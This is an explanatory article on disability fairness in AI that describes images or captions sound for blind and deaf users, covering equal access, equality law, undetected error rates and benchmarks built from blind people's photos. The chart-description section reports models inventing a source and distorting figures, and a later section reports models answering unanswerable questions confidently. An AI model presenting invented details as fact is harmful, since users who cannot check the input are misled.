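# Disability fairness in AI that stands in for sight or hearing: accessible data, models and tests

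## Why fairness is different when AI stands in for sight or hearing

Sensory assistive AI is software that turns sights or sounds into a form a disabled person can perceive. A blind person can hold a phone over a tin, and an app such as Microsoft's Seeing AI, or Be My AI inside the Be My Eyes app, reads out what the tin contains. A deaf person in a video meeting can follow live captions from speech-recognition software. When a doorbell rings, a phone can detect the sound and send a vibrating alert to the wrist of someone who cannot hear it.

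AI tools that stand in for sight or hearing are now ordinary consumer products. *The Perceptual Gap* (Choudhury, 2026) reports more than 500,000 Android downloads each for Lookout and TapTapSee, two apps that identify objects for blind and low-vision (BLV) people, who are blind or have limited sight even with correction. Otter, a captioning app, has passed five million, though many hearing people use it to take notes. Most phones and video-call programs also have built-in captions, so deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) people, who have little or no hearing, often don't need a special app.

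Many current photo describers run on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Developers adjust the model until its output resembles its training data, here mostly pictures paired with descriptions that people wrote. They then grade it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with reference answers. Captioning software is built and tested in much the same way, using recordings and transcripts. For both training and testing, someone who can see the picture or hear the recording has to supply the right answer. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that for photo description this is usually a sighted crowdworker, and most of these workers do not know what a blind person wants from the picture.

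### The usual test

Researchers who study fairness in AI often begin with a group fairness measure, a test that compares a system's accuracy or error rates between groups of people. In its simplest form the test requires that

P(correct | group A) = P(correct | group B)

An AI system should be equally likely to give a correct output for people in every group. Face analysis is a familiar example of unequal accuracy. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, recalls that researchers found much higher error rates for black women than for white men in prominent face-analysis systems. IBM, where Trewin worked, then rebalanced its own system's training data and cut the disparity by an order of magnitude.

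Comparing groups works well for face analysis because one system handles both groups, an examiner can check every answer against the face, and the remedy is fairly obvious, which is to add more faces from the neglected group. Researchers can run the same sort of comparison on parts of the assistive problem. Tang and colleagues cite work showing that large general-purpose models fail to recognise white canes in images and to transcribe stuttered speech. These are ordinary group disparities, which better data might well reduce.

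A blind person may use an app to identify a tin in a cupboard, but a sighted person just looks at it, so there is no accuracy figure for sighted users to compare with the one for blind users. A developer can compare the app's accuracy for blind women and blind men, or for younger and older blind people, and find no difference, even though all of them know less about what is in the cupboard than the sighted person does.

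### Information that other people already have

The short workshop paper *Fairness Issues in AI Systems that Augment Sensory Abilities* (Findlater, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) focuses on how fairness differs when AI stands in for sight or hearing. A caption or photo description gives a disabled person information that non-disabled people nearby already have, whereas many AI products generate something nobody had before, such as a film recommendation or a forecast. The fair comparison is therefore with a person who sees or hears. The aim is equal access, meaning that a disabled person should get the information a non-disabled person in the same situation would have, with comparable reliability, effort and privacy.

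Privacy belongs in that definition because a blind user has to send a picture somewhere to get a description, while a sighted woman can read her own pregnancy test without anyone else learning the result. Findlater and colleagues mention a published set of photos taken by users of VizWiz, a service that answers blind people's questions about their pictures. The private material in those photos included prescriptions, credit cards, family photos and pregnancy test results.

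They also argue that because a photo is inaccessible to the blind person who took it, and a sound clip to the deaf person who recorded it, these users lack control at several points where other people would have some.

Blind people who use AI in place of sight are shut out of visual explanations of its output. A common way to explain why a model gave an output for an image is to lay a heat map over the picture, marking the regions that mattered. Choudhury calls the result a "perceptual gap", because the input and the explanation are both visual and the user doesn't rely on sight. Choudhury searched four main publication venues for accessibility research and found 1,092 accessibility papers that also mentioned machine learning or a related technique. Of those, 147 used a word like "explainable" or "interpretable", and Choudhury judged that five dealt with the problem. Five more turned up elsewhere.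 Keyword searches miss some papers, but ten is still a small number. The gap is narrower for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, since text is quicker to read than to hear and some explanations of audio are already visual. One example is a spectrogram, a picture of sound frequencies over time, although few laypeople can make sense of one.

Users also have trouble improving the system themselves. Some tools let people train a recogniser on their own belongings or the sounds of their home. To do this, a blind user needs to know whether each photo was well lit. A deaf user needs a non-auditory sign of whether a recording is good, and Findlater and colleagues note that the user may not know whether the sound occurred during the recording.

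If software announces a friend and the person approaching is a stranger, a blind user may have nothing to check the announcement against. Findlater and colleagues write that some people trust the system too much, while others ask a sighted person to double-check, which makes them less independent. Their paper reports no new experiment, and its evidence on over-trust comes from an earlier study of blind people and automatic captions for social media images. Participants in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of what disabled people tell AI assistants about themselves, still verified answers that mattered for accessibility or took them to someone they trusted.

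Even an accurate sound-alert system needs a way to choose which sounds to report. A quiet office still has a ticking clock, typing, traffic and the hum of the heating. Most DHH participants in one study that Findlater and colleagues cite wanted such a system to filter out unimportant noises, which means somebody has to decide what is unimportant. Hearing people do this continually for themselves, and can change their minds when a hum starts to sound like a fault. A deaf user has to rely on the developer's decision and never learns about the sounds it removed.

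Researchers disagree about how far to take the comparison with a sighted or hearing person. Tang and colleagues, drawing on a strand of disability studies called crip theory, object to using non-disabled perception as the yardstick. For example, much navigation software steers blind walkers towards the widest open space because it assumes obstacles are bad, but cane users rely on objects along the route as landmarks, so the widest open space is worse for them. They also doubt that a picture has one correct description, since a car enthusiast and a graphic designer would describe the same vehicle differently. In *What is the Point of Fairness?*, Bennett and Keyes (2019) go further and argue that fairness is the wrong frame. They argue that computer vision for blind people moves judgment from the user to an expensive commercial black box, treats vision as the superior sense and lends respectability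 to surveillance technology, and that none of this would change if the system worked equally well for everyone.

These criticisms are reasons not to simply copy a sighted person's description, but they are much weaker as objections to comparing reliability. A blind walker who wants to hear about the bollards and not the open space still needs the bollards to be where the software reports them. Equal access is therefore best understood to mean that disabled people get the information they want, and that it is as reliable, as easy to get and as private as it would be for a sighted or hearing person.

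### Why disability fits group tests badly

Trewin gives reasons to expect trouble when developers run group tests among disabled users. Disability has many dimensions, people can have several disabilities at once, and their condition may change over time. Machine learning finds patterns across many similar cases, and engineers often discard unusual data points as noise, so a population made up largely of unusual cases fares poorly at both steps. Gathering a balanced data set, the remedy that worked for faces, is much harder with so many forms and degrees of disability.

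People also have good reason not to disclose a disability. Trewin cites a field experiment in which job applications that disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome drew 26% fewer positive responses from employers, although neither condition was likely to affect the work. US students were suing the testing organisation ACT at the time for passing on information about their disabilities to colleges. So the disability labels that group tests depend on are often missing, and people who supply them take a risk.

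Trewin discusses the version of group fairness used for selection decisions. By that standard, if 50 of 1,000 job applicants are disabled, a shortlist of 20 should include about one disabled person. Much of the writing on AI and disability deals with decisions of this sort. For instance, *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) examines AI that helps officials or doctors make decisions about disabled people in benefits and healthcare. With sensory tools, the disabled person is the user rather than a candidate for selection, but Trewin's three objections to group tests still apply.

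A group test needs explicit disability information. A dedicated app for blind people partly has this, because most of its users are blind, but a general assistant like ChatGPT has it only if the user volunteers it. An aggregate figure can also hide a badly served subgroup. For example, using invented numbers, suppose 95 of a photo describer's 100 users get correct answers 96% of the time, while the other five, who have a hand tremor as well as low vision, get them 60% of the time. The average is 94%, which looks fine. Trewin adds that testing every possible subgroup is impractical and that there will rarely be enough people in each to give a reliable figure. Finally, a group test cannot accommodate genuine differences between groups. This last objection matters most for the tools discussed here, because whether a person can perceive the input is a genuine difference.

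Trewin considers an alternative, individual fairness, under which similar people should get similar outcomes. It does not require anyone to declare a disability, but someone has to define "similar" fairly for each application. Trewin warns that bias can easily enter that definition, for example when a test counts the time a person takes. Equal access is somewhat like individual fairness, in that it compares two people in the same room at the same moment, one hearing an announcement and the other reading its caption.

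### Equality law and the duty to adjust

Lawyers dealt with this problem long before it arose in AI, and they did not rely on equal treatment alone. Ordinary discrimination law forbids treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex, as well as neutral-looking rules that put one group at a disadvantage without good justification. For disability, legislators added a positive duty to act.

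Under section 20 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, if an organisation's practices, its buildings or the lack of an aid put a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage "in comparison with persons who are not disabled", the organisation must take reasonable steps to deal with the disadvantage. If the disadvantage concerns information, those steps include providing it in an accessible format. The organisation may not pass the cost on to the disabled person. Findlater and colleagues arrived at the same comparison nine years later.

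Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, show how demanding the duty to make reasonable adjustments can be. Courts judge "reasonable" by an objective standard, and have held that an adjustment can be reasonable when there is merely a prospect that it will work. Organisations that serve the public must plan for disabled customers they have never met. Treating disabled people more favourably than others is lawful, whereas favouring one sex or ethnic group generally is not, and Britain's highest court said in 2004 that the law "necessarily entails an element of more favourable treatment". An engineer who only equalised accuracy across groups would therefore not have done enough under disability law.

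The United Nations and the United States use similar language. The UN's *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* treats the denial of reasonable accommodation as a form of discrimination, and commits states to ensuring that disabled people have access to information and communications on an equal basis with others. The US Department of Justice's *ADA Requirements*, guidance on the Americans with Disabilities Act, tells public bodies and businesses that communication with people who have vision, hearing or speech disabilities should be "equally effective as communication with people without disabilities". A person hired to read to a blind customer must be able to do so effectively, accurately and impartially. US health regulations, published in the eCFR, the online code of federal rules, add that communication aids must be free and timely and must protect the person's privacy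 and independence.

American law does not require organisations to take on an undue burden to accommodate disabled people, and the Justice Department's guidance sets no error rate above which a reader or captioner counts as inaccurate. British service providers need not change the fundamental character of what they offer. A restaurant, for example, does not have to start a takeaway. Binns and Kirkham infer that a company whose service is intrinsically AI-based will probably not have to provide a non-AI alternative. By the same reasoning, a hospital that uses automatic captions with a deaf patient has a weaker case for refusing an alternative, because its service is medicine and the captions are only an aid. Enforcement is also poor. Disabled people must usually bring the claim themselves and, in disputes over services, may have to pay the other side's costs if they lose. To complain about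 a wrong caption, a person must also first find out that it was wrong.

### Errors that nobody catches

That last difficulty can be put into numbers. Let e be the error rate, the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, and let d be the share of those errors that the user catches. The user then misses a fraction 1 − d of the wrong outputs, so the share of all outputs that are wrong and also get past the user is

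u = e × (1 − d)

The undetected error rate is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong without the user noticing. Suppose a photo describer has an error rate of 5% and two people use it. One can see the picture well enough to catch 90% of the errors, and the other catches 50%. The undetected error rate is then 0.5% for the first person and 2.5% for the second.

| Out of 1,000 descriptions | User who catches 90% | User who catches 50% |
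|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong and caught | 45 | 25 |
| Wrong and believed | 5 | 25 |
| Undetected error rate u | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The system passes the group fairness test because it is right 95% of the time for both users, yet one user is misled five times as often as the other. Each user's rate of being misled is proportional to the system's error rate, so the ratio stays at five however accurate the model becomes, as long as each user keeps catching the same share of errors. Better accuracy is still worthwhile because it shrinks the absolute gap, from 2 percentage points at an error rate of 5% to 0.4 points at 1%. But making both users equally likely to be misled would require unequal accuracy, with an error rate of 1% for the user now misled more often and 5% for the other.

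The share of errors caught, d, depends on the situation as much as on the person. Choudhury observes that a blind user can verify some parts of a description by touch, hearing or smell but not others, such as colour, and that the background of a photo can be checked at home but often not outdoors. Researchers have measured how many errors blind people catch in particular tasks, but no single figure will cover every task. Maximising d alone would be a mistake, because a user who disbelieves every description catches every error but gets nothing from the tool.

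The share of errors a user catches, d, may fall as systems improve. Elavsky and Bearfield (2025), in *Playing telephone with generative models*, use the term "verification disability" for a situation in which a system gives people no adequate means of testing what it tells them, and "compelled reliance" for what follows, when people have no reasonable alternative to trusting it. They reason that consistently distrusting a mostly correct system leads to worse results than consistently trusting it. At an error rate of 5%, a user who ignores every description rejects 95 correct ones for every five wrong ones. Trusting the system is therefore sensible, but it leaves the user exposed whenever the system is wrong. If the error rate fell from 5% to 2% and the user, reassured, went from catching half the errors to catching none, the undetected error rate would only drop from 2.5% to 2%.

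Elavsky and Bearfield also show what such errors look like. They gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 a bar chart about wage theft and asked for a description. A fresh session then drew a new chart from the description alone, and they repeated the cycle. The original values were 5.3, 4.1, 3.8, 0.34 and "more than 19". The Claude sequence ended with 5.5, 4.5, 4, 0.5 and 19, while the ChatGPT sequence turned "more than 19" into 19.1. When asked for a description specifically for a blind person, both models left out significant information and invented a source, the "Economic Policy Foundation". The demonstration used only one chart, and Elavsky and Bearfield call it a provocation and do not claim it was a controlled experiment. Far stronger models have since replaced both systems. The results are still instructive because the wrong numbers are plausible. A sighted reader would spot the errors in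 seconds by looking at the chart, but a blind reader given only the text would have no reason to suspect them.

### "Better than nothing"

One objection is that mistakes by these tools are product defects, like a weak battery, and that calling them unfair is confusing. On this view, the app takes nothing from anyone. Before such tools existed, a blind person alone with a tin had no description of it at all, so a description that is right 95% of the time is a large gain.

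For many everyday purposes an imperfect description is worth having, and the person who uses it is the one to judge that. But how far this extends depends on the undetected error rate, u, which is the share of answers that are wrong and that the user believes. Suppose a correct answer has value B to the user, a wrong answer that the user believes does harm C, and an error the user catches does no harm. If 5% of answers are wrong, the app is better than no app as long as 0.95 × B is greater than u × C. For a user who is misled 0.5% of the time, that holds until an undetected error does 190 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. For a user who is misled 2.5% of the time, the limit is 38 times. Both would benefit from using the app to choose a shirt. For tasks where the harm falls between those limits, perhaps telling two medicines apart, the same app at the same accuracy helps the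 first user and harms the second.

Comparing AI with no help at all is also often wrong, because people have other options. Blind people ask a neighbour, call a sighted volunteer, feel the shape of the packet or leave the decision until later. They will do one of these things if they realise they don't know what is in a bottle, but not if the AI has given them a confident wrong answer. Alternatives can also disappear, as when an organisation stops paying for an interpreter because automatic captions are available. The captions have then replaced something better than nothing, and the legal standard that applies is equally effective communication.

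Buyers normally punish a bad product by returning it and warning their friends. To do that they have to notice the defect, and many people who rely on AI in place of sight or hearing cannot. Outside experts are little help, since most of the apps in Choudhury's survey are proprietary and closed to auditors. User satisfaction is also weak evidence of quality. Tang and colleagues cite the deaf scholar Maartje De Meulder, who warns that many deaf people have put up with poor interpreting all their lives and may take a signing avatar for one more style they have to learn to understand. They also cite a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China, fewer than 10% of whom could fully understand the sign language interpretation on television. Those broadcasts would still have met a "better than nothing" standard.

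Many faults in these tools, such as a slow app, an irritating voice or a clumsy menu, are only matters of quality. An error rate becomes a matter of fairness when the people harmed by the errors cannot see or hear the evidence of them and everyone else in the room can.

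## Vision models tested on photos taken by blind people

Developers train and test image models mostly on pictures from the web, which sighted people took and judged good enough to post. A blind person photographing a tin cannot check whether the label faces the camera, whether the whole tin is in the shot or whether the light is on. Accuracy on web pictures is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will give that person a wrong answer. Measuring those errors requires photos taken by blind people, and nearly all the research so far relies on two collections of them, VizWiz and ORBIT.

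### Who took the pictures

VizWiz began as a phone app that let blind people take a picture, add a question if they had one, and get an answer from a sighted person elsewhere. For *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) collected 39,181 of these pictures and had five crowdworkers label each one. The workers marked blur, too much or too little light, fingers or other objects in the way, items partly out of frame, and pictures that needed rotating. They also marked whether a sighted person could recognise the content well enough to caption it.

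Photos taken by blind people often have quality problems. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, started with 23,431 VizWiz photos and kept the 14,398 that contained text and that most of the five workers could recognise. At least four of the five reported a quality problem in 38% of these photos, while only 18% passed a similarly strict test for having none. They also cite a check of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packaging, only 46% of which were legible.

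The other collection, *ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021), contains videos that blind and low-vision people filmed of their own belongings on their phones. The researchers collected them for software that learns to recognise an object from a few examples, including teachable recognisers, which users train on their own things (covered in a later section). Sixty-seven people contributed 3,822 videos of 486 objects. They filmed each object alone and again among other things, starting with the phone close to the object and then drawing back, so many of the opening frames show only part of it.

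VizWiz photos come from people who wanted to know something at that moment, so they are closer to daily use than ORBIT's. ORBIT better covers the things blind people own, including guide canes, Braille displays, talking-book players and liquid level indicators, which warn a person pouring a drink that the cup is nearly full. The 200 standard object categories that researchers used to label part of VizWiz include no such items. The VizWiz photos are also old, and phone cameras now focus better and work better in dim rooms, though a better camera doesn't help when a label faces the wrong way.

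### Twenty-five versions of CLIP

The first large test on both collections used CLIP, an OpenAI model that other developers have built into many image systems. Developers train CLIP on pictures from the web and their captions. Training adjusts two components, one for pictures and one for text, until they produce similar vectors (lists of numbers) for a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar vectors for mismatched pairs.

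CLIP can then sort pictures into categories that nobody trained it to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. A researcher writes down the possible labels, say "mug", "keys" and "guide cane". The text component turns each label into a vector, the picture component does the same with the photo, and the software chooses the label whose vector points in the most similar direction:

prediction = the label c with the largest cos(picture vector, text vector of c)

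In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023), Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, tested 25 versions of CLIP trained on 80 million to 3.8 billion picture-caption pairs. They compared accuracy on VizWiz and ORBIT with accuracy on two standard collections of web pictures, MS-COCO and Open Images, using 80,000 to 100,000 pictures from each. Average accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on the blind users' pictures. The gap was 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst, and no version reached parity.

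The researchers gave CLIP the same number of options in every test, but the objects differed between collections, so some of the 15 points may reflect harder objects rather than worse photos. They therefore fitted a regression within each collection to estimate the effect of each quality problem with everything else equal. In ORBIT, poor lighting lowered the chance of a correct answer by 23 points on average, blur by 11, and a rotated view or an obstruction by 9 each. In VizWiz, the drops were 8 points for poor lighting, 1 for blur, 8 for rotation and 14 for obstruction. Bad framing also reduced accuracy in VizWiz. It seemed to help in ORBIT, but only because the badly framed shots there were mostly the close-ups at the start of each video.

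The type of object also mattered. The researchers gave CLIP frames showing an object that assists blind people and had it choose the object's name from 20 options, 19 of which were names of ordinary objects. They then repeated the test with an ordinary object as the target. Random guessing would score 5%.

| Average accuracy, 25 versions of CLIP | Object alone | Object among clutter | Alone, five example images | Clutter, five example images |
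|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objects | 58.9% | 50.9% | 88.3% | 69.1% |
| Assistive objects | 41.8% | 25.8% | 86.2% | 54.5% |
| Gap in points | 17.1 | 25.1 | 2.1 | 14.6 |

When given only object names, CLIP scored 21 points lower on assistive objects than on ordinary ones, averaged over the plain and cluttered scenes. The gap was 25 points for objects that only blind people use, such as guide canes. Image quality problems generally lowered scores no more for assistive objects than for ordinary ones, so in a blurred photo of a cane, the loss from the blur mostly adds to the loss from the type of object.

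Massiceti and colleagues traced the gap between assistive and ordinary objects to the captions. They listed 222 names for assistive objects and 312 for ordinary ones, and counted how often each occurred in three very large public sets of web captions. After adjusting for the different numbers of names, ordinary objects came up 16 to 17 times as often. The largest set, LAION-2B, had about 71,000 mentions of assistive objects in 2.3 billion captions. The count misses any cane that is pictured but not named in the caption, but such a picture would teach CLIP little about the word "cane" anyway.

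Across the 25 versions, accuracy rose with the amount of training data for both assistive and ordinary objects, and the gap between them stayed roughly constant. The captions may explain this. LAION-2B has seven times as many noun phrases as the smaller LAION-400M but less than four times as many different ones, and ordinary objects dominate both sets to almost the same degree. Collecting more of the web therefore adds mugs and canes in about the same proportions. To change the proportions, someone would have to look specifically for pictures of assistive devices, and the researchers suggest collecting them from the websites of companies that sell the devices.

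An easier fix used five example images of each object. The researchers averaged the images' vectors for each object, then matched each new picture to the nearest average. This method doesn't use CLIP's text component, so it no longer matters that captions seldom contain the object's name. When the object was alone, the gap fell from 17.1 points to 2.1, which implies that CLIP could already recognize a Braille note-taker by its appearance and mostly lacked the connection to its name. When the object was among clutter, as people's belongings usually are, a gap of nearly 15 points remained even with 40 examples. The method also needed a version of CLIP trained on a very large dataset. The remaining gap was nine to ten times as large for versions trained on fewer than 100 million image-text pairs as for those trained on more than a billion.

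Weaknesses in CLIP also appear in products built on it. DALL-E 2, an image generator that used CLIP in its training, drew the requested object in 74 of 80 pictures of ordinary objects but in only 18 of 80 pictures of assistive ones. A request for a guide cane could produce an ordinary walking stick. Blind people often describe things by touch, but CLIP was 7 percentage points less accurate when researchers described an object by its material than by its colour. The captions mentioned colours about four times as often as materials.

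### Product photos and four models of 2025

CLIP only chooses from a list, whereas the apps blind people now use generate free-form descriptions. Garg and colleagues tested newer models that generate such descriptions on one everyday task, identifying the product a person is holding. They presented the work at a human-computer interaction conference in April 2026.

The study began with a March 2025 survey of 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who used screen readers and already used AI to describe pictures. About three quarters used it to identify products at least once a week. Around two thirds said they would mostly or always rely on AI alone to read a food label, and 45% said the same of a medicine label, although several of the tools warn against that. The most common error was a caption that was true but left out the detail the person wanted, such as "beans" without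 the type of bean. Some captions were wrong, as when one respondent's app identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic.

Based on the survey, the researchers labelled each photo with the product, brand and variety, for example kidney beans, Great Value, light red. They kept only photos that showed a single product they could identify with confidence, sometimes after searching for the packaging online. That left 1,859 photos, of which 729 had no quality problem and 1,130 had at least one. Four researchers spent more than three months on just the poor-quality photos, because crowdworkers had often skipped the brand or got it wrong.

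Four vision-language models then captioned every photo. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are commercial. Anyone can download Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B and run them on their own computers, which matters to users who worry about where their pictures go. At the time of the survey, the three most popular tools among those 86 people all ran on a GPT-4-class model. The researchers graded all 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written which. They allowed small spelling mistakes but failed any caption with a wrong or missing brand, or with an error that changed the meaning, such as grilled chicken for fried. On a trial batch, their agreement was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

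| Share of products identified correctly | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quality problem | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| One problem | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several problems | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| All photos with problems | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

Blind people also took the 729 good photos, and GPT-4.1 missed only 11 of them. This shows that a photo isn't harder to caption just because a blind person took it, and that the commercial models know American groceries. GPT-4.1 missed 284 of the 1,130 poor photos. If a user catches half of all errors, as in one of the earlier examples, about one in eight captions of poor photos will be both wrong and believed, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for good photos.

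Sighted people had identified the product in every test photo, including the poor ones, so GPT-4.1's failures on 25% of the poor photos were all on products that a sighted person could identify from the same picture. The test left out photos that sighted people could not make out, as well as photos of books, clothes or several products at once. Accuracy across everything blind people photograph could be lower.

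To estimate the cost of each problem separately, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that are either right or wrong. Simplified, and with GPT-4.1 as the reference model, it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = 3.64 − 2.14 × blur − 1.86 × framing − 1.58 × rotation + 1.19 × (blur and framing) + …

Here p is the probability of a correct caption, and each variable is 1 if at least two of five workers reported the problem and 0 otherwise. With no problems, the odds of a correct caption are e^3.64, or about 38 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. Blur multiplies the odds by e^−2.14, or 0.12, which lowers them to about 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. The researchers report this as an 88% cut in the odds, which is not the same as an 88-point fall in accuracy.

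The positive term at the end means a second problem does less damage than it would alone. If the effects of blur and bad framing simply added up, the probability for a photo with both would be 41%, but the fitted model gives 70%. The effects also differ between models, which the averages don't show. Rotation was the least harmful problem for GPT-4.1 and Llama but the most harmful for Molmo, while bad framing was the most harmful for Gemini. An app developer who switches models could therefore keep the same overall accuracy but make the app worse for a user who tends to hold packets upside down.

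Small differences in framing could decide whether a model identified a product. One photo showed a box of Mucinex, a chest medicine, blurred and turned on its side with half of the letter M outside the picture, and all four models failed to identify it. In another photo, just as blurred and also on its side, the M was fully in view and three of the four succeeded. When a photo cut off most of the word "Sprite" on a box of Sprite Zero, GPT-4.1 identified it as Dr Pepper Zero and the other three as Pepsi. Both are real drinks that come in boxes of twelve, so the wording of the answers would have given a user no reason to suspect a mistake.

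### How a wrong caption gets a good score

Garg and colleagues graded by hand because the usual automatic scores would have missed many of these errors. These scores compare a model's caption with reference captions that people wrote for the same picture, and reward shared words or similar meaning. Suppose the reference is "a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero cans in a blue cardboard box". The caption "a twelve-pack of Pepsi Zero cans in a blue cardboard box" matches it in ten words out of eleven. The caption "Sprite Zero, 12 cans" is correct but shares only three words with the reference. On F1, a common measure that balances the share of the caption's words found in the reference against the share of the reference's words found in the caption, the wrong caption scores 0.91 and the right one 0.40. F1 gives the brand name the same weight as "cardboard", although the brand is what the person holding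 the box needs to know.

Some scores compare the caption with the picture instead of matching words. CLIPScore, a popular one, relies on CLIP, whose accuracy drops on photos taken by blind people. A language model can also judge captions, but Garg and colleagues decided against this because such judges can be lenient about small differences, like the one between Coke Zero and Diet Coke.

Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, built an automatic grader for walking directions. Six blind and low-vision participants judged sample descriptions and preferred, for instance, distances in metres or steps to vague warnings about traffic. Sighted annotators then scored over 2,000 descriptions on criteria based on those preferences, and the grader learned to predict the scores. It agreed with human judges more closely than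 existing graders did. But the team kept only street scenes that sighted annotators could make out and that had at least five detectable objects, so the grader's reliability on blurred or crooked pictures is unknown.

### The Copenhagen questionnaire and its five tasks

Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, told Hildebrandt (2026) in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* that standard tests gave his group little help with this problem. The pictures usually came from sighted people and showed a clear subject, and the questions were short. His group and colleagues at Copenhagen and at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh built their own tests from a questionnaire.

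*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 106 people with visual impairments through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Blind participants had helped refine the questions over two rounds. Among the respondents, 87% used AI as a visual assistant or would use it that way. Their most common complaint was inaccuracy, and many also said they struggled to verify what the AI told them. They also mentioned handwriting, Braille, banknotes, poor lighting, cultural references and languages other than English.

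The team turned these complaints into five tasks and used them to test twelve small models that anyone can download. Each model had between 3 and 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Not every model could do every task.

| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Captions for VizWiz photos | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| Captions for VizWiz photos with cultural content | 47.4 | 76.9 |
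| Questions about VizWiz photos, in English | 40.2 | 75.6 |
| The same kind of questions in 34 other languages | 16.9 | 44.9 |
| Turning pictures of Braille into English | 2.0 | 73.8 |
| Naming everyday objects in ORBIT videos | 52.2 | 69.8 |
| Naming assistive objects in ORBIT videos | 20.8 | 44.2 |
| Questions about colour, shape or number in ORBIT videos | 56.0 | 78.2 |
| Questions about position in ORBIT videos | 46.3 | 64.1 |
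| Questions that the ORBIT video cannot answer | 7.7 | 17.7 |

All the scores are out of 100, but they measure different things. The captioning scores come from a version of CLIPScore and are not percentages of correct captions, so a model could score 81 and still often mistake a Sprite for a Pepsi. The two models that did best on the English questions, PaliGemma and MiniCPM, had VizWiz questions in their training data, which may partly explain their lead. Their scores also dropped the most in other languages, often because they answered in English.

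Some of the drop in the language scores may also come from translation errors. The researchers used software to translate 500 questions and their answers, and when people who spoke seven of the languages checked samples, they found errors in about one translation in six. The most common error was turning a brand name, such as Diet Coke or Dr Pepper, into ordinary words. But most models' scores fell so far (PaliGemma's went from 75.6 to 16.9) that translation errors are unlikely to account for the whole drop.

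Seven of the eight models that attempted Braille scored below 10, and the eighth, Qwen2-VL, scored 74. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 on computer-made images of Braille sentences, and its score rose from 8.5 to as much as 86. Most of the gain came from the first 30,000 examples, which is very few for model training. The earlier training data evidently contained little Braille. The test images were also computer-made, with artificial blur and distortion, so it is still unknown how well the trained model would read a blind person's photo of a Braille page.

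Each of the seven models that handled video scored 21 to 35 points lower on assistive objects than on everyday ones. CLIP had also done worse on assistive objects two years earlier, though in a different test. CLIP chose among 20 names, while these models answered in their own words and a language model graded the answers. Still, newer and more capable models had not closed the gap, which fits the explanation that captions for assistive objects are scarce. The images of both kinds of object came from the same blind people's phones, so photo quality cannot explain most of the difference.

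### Knowing when not to answer

The 294 questions that could not be answered from the video test abstention, which means declining to answer when the input does not support an answer. In one case, the question was what a parcel said, but the video showed no usable writing on it. A model answered "Amazon" instead of saying that the video did not contain enough information.

Scores between 7.7 and 17.7 are very low, but the test may have been harsher than intended. The instructions for question writers gave "Is there an X in the image?", where X was absent, as an example of an unanswerable question. But "no" is a sensible answer if someone asks whether there are mangoes next to the toy and none are visible, and the same instructions elsewhere list it as the right one. A model that answered "no" could have lost the mark without inventing anything.

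Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried instructing the models to reply "Not enough information" when the video was insufficient. Every model improved on the unanswerable questions, but most still scored 50 at best. MiniCPM and Phi-3.5 improved much more, but also began refusing questions they could have answered. A user who gets that reply about a good photo has to take another one needlessly.

How readily a model should decline depends on what the answer is for. With B and C as before (the value of a correct answer and the harm of a wrong one that the user believes), and p the chance that the answer is correct, answering beats declining when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, that is, when

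p > C / (B + C)

The model should answer a question about the colour of a shirt if it is more likely right than wrong, because a mistake does about as much harm as a correct answer does good. A mistake about a medicine might do 99 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, so there the model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. Ordinary accuracy scores don't reflect this difference because wrong answers and refusals both score zero, which gives developers who want a high score a reason to make the model guess.

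Garg and colleagues noticed that many failed captions contained correct pieces, such as the right brand with the wrong flavour. They propose that a model give the pieces that are probably right and leave out the rest, so the user can decide whether to take another photo or ask someone. One way to find the doubtful pieces is to generate several captions of the same photo and see which details change. This would probably have helped with the box of Sprite Zero if repeated captions had varied between Pepsi and Dr Pepper, but not if the model had produced Pepsi every time.

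### Tests published in 2026

More recent work has added harder material, but it has mostly tested small or older models. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 761 first-person videos totalling 47 hours. About 44 hours come from visually impaired people who post videos online, and trained annotators filmed the rest after studying those recordings. The footage includes blocked lenses, bad exposure and upside-down cameras. One part of the test checks whether a model notices that the picture has become unreliable and tells the user to adjust the camera. The paper reports that models still struggled, above all when they had to warn a walker of a hazard without being asked. The models it describes as representative of the field, such as Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2-VL, date from 2024.

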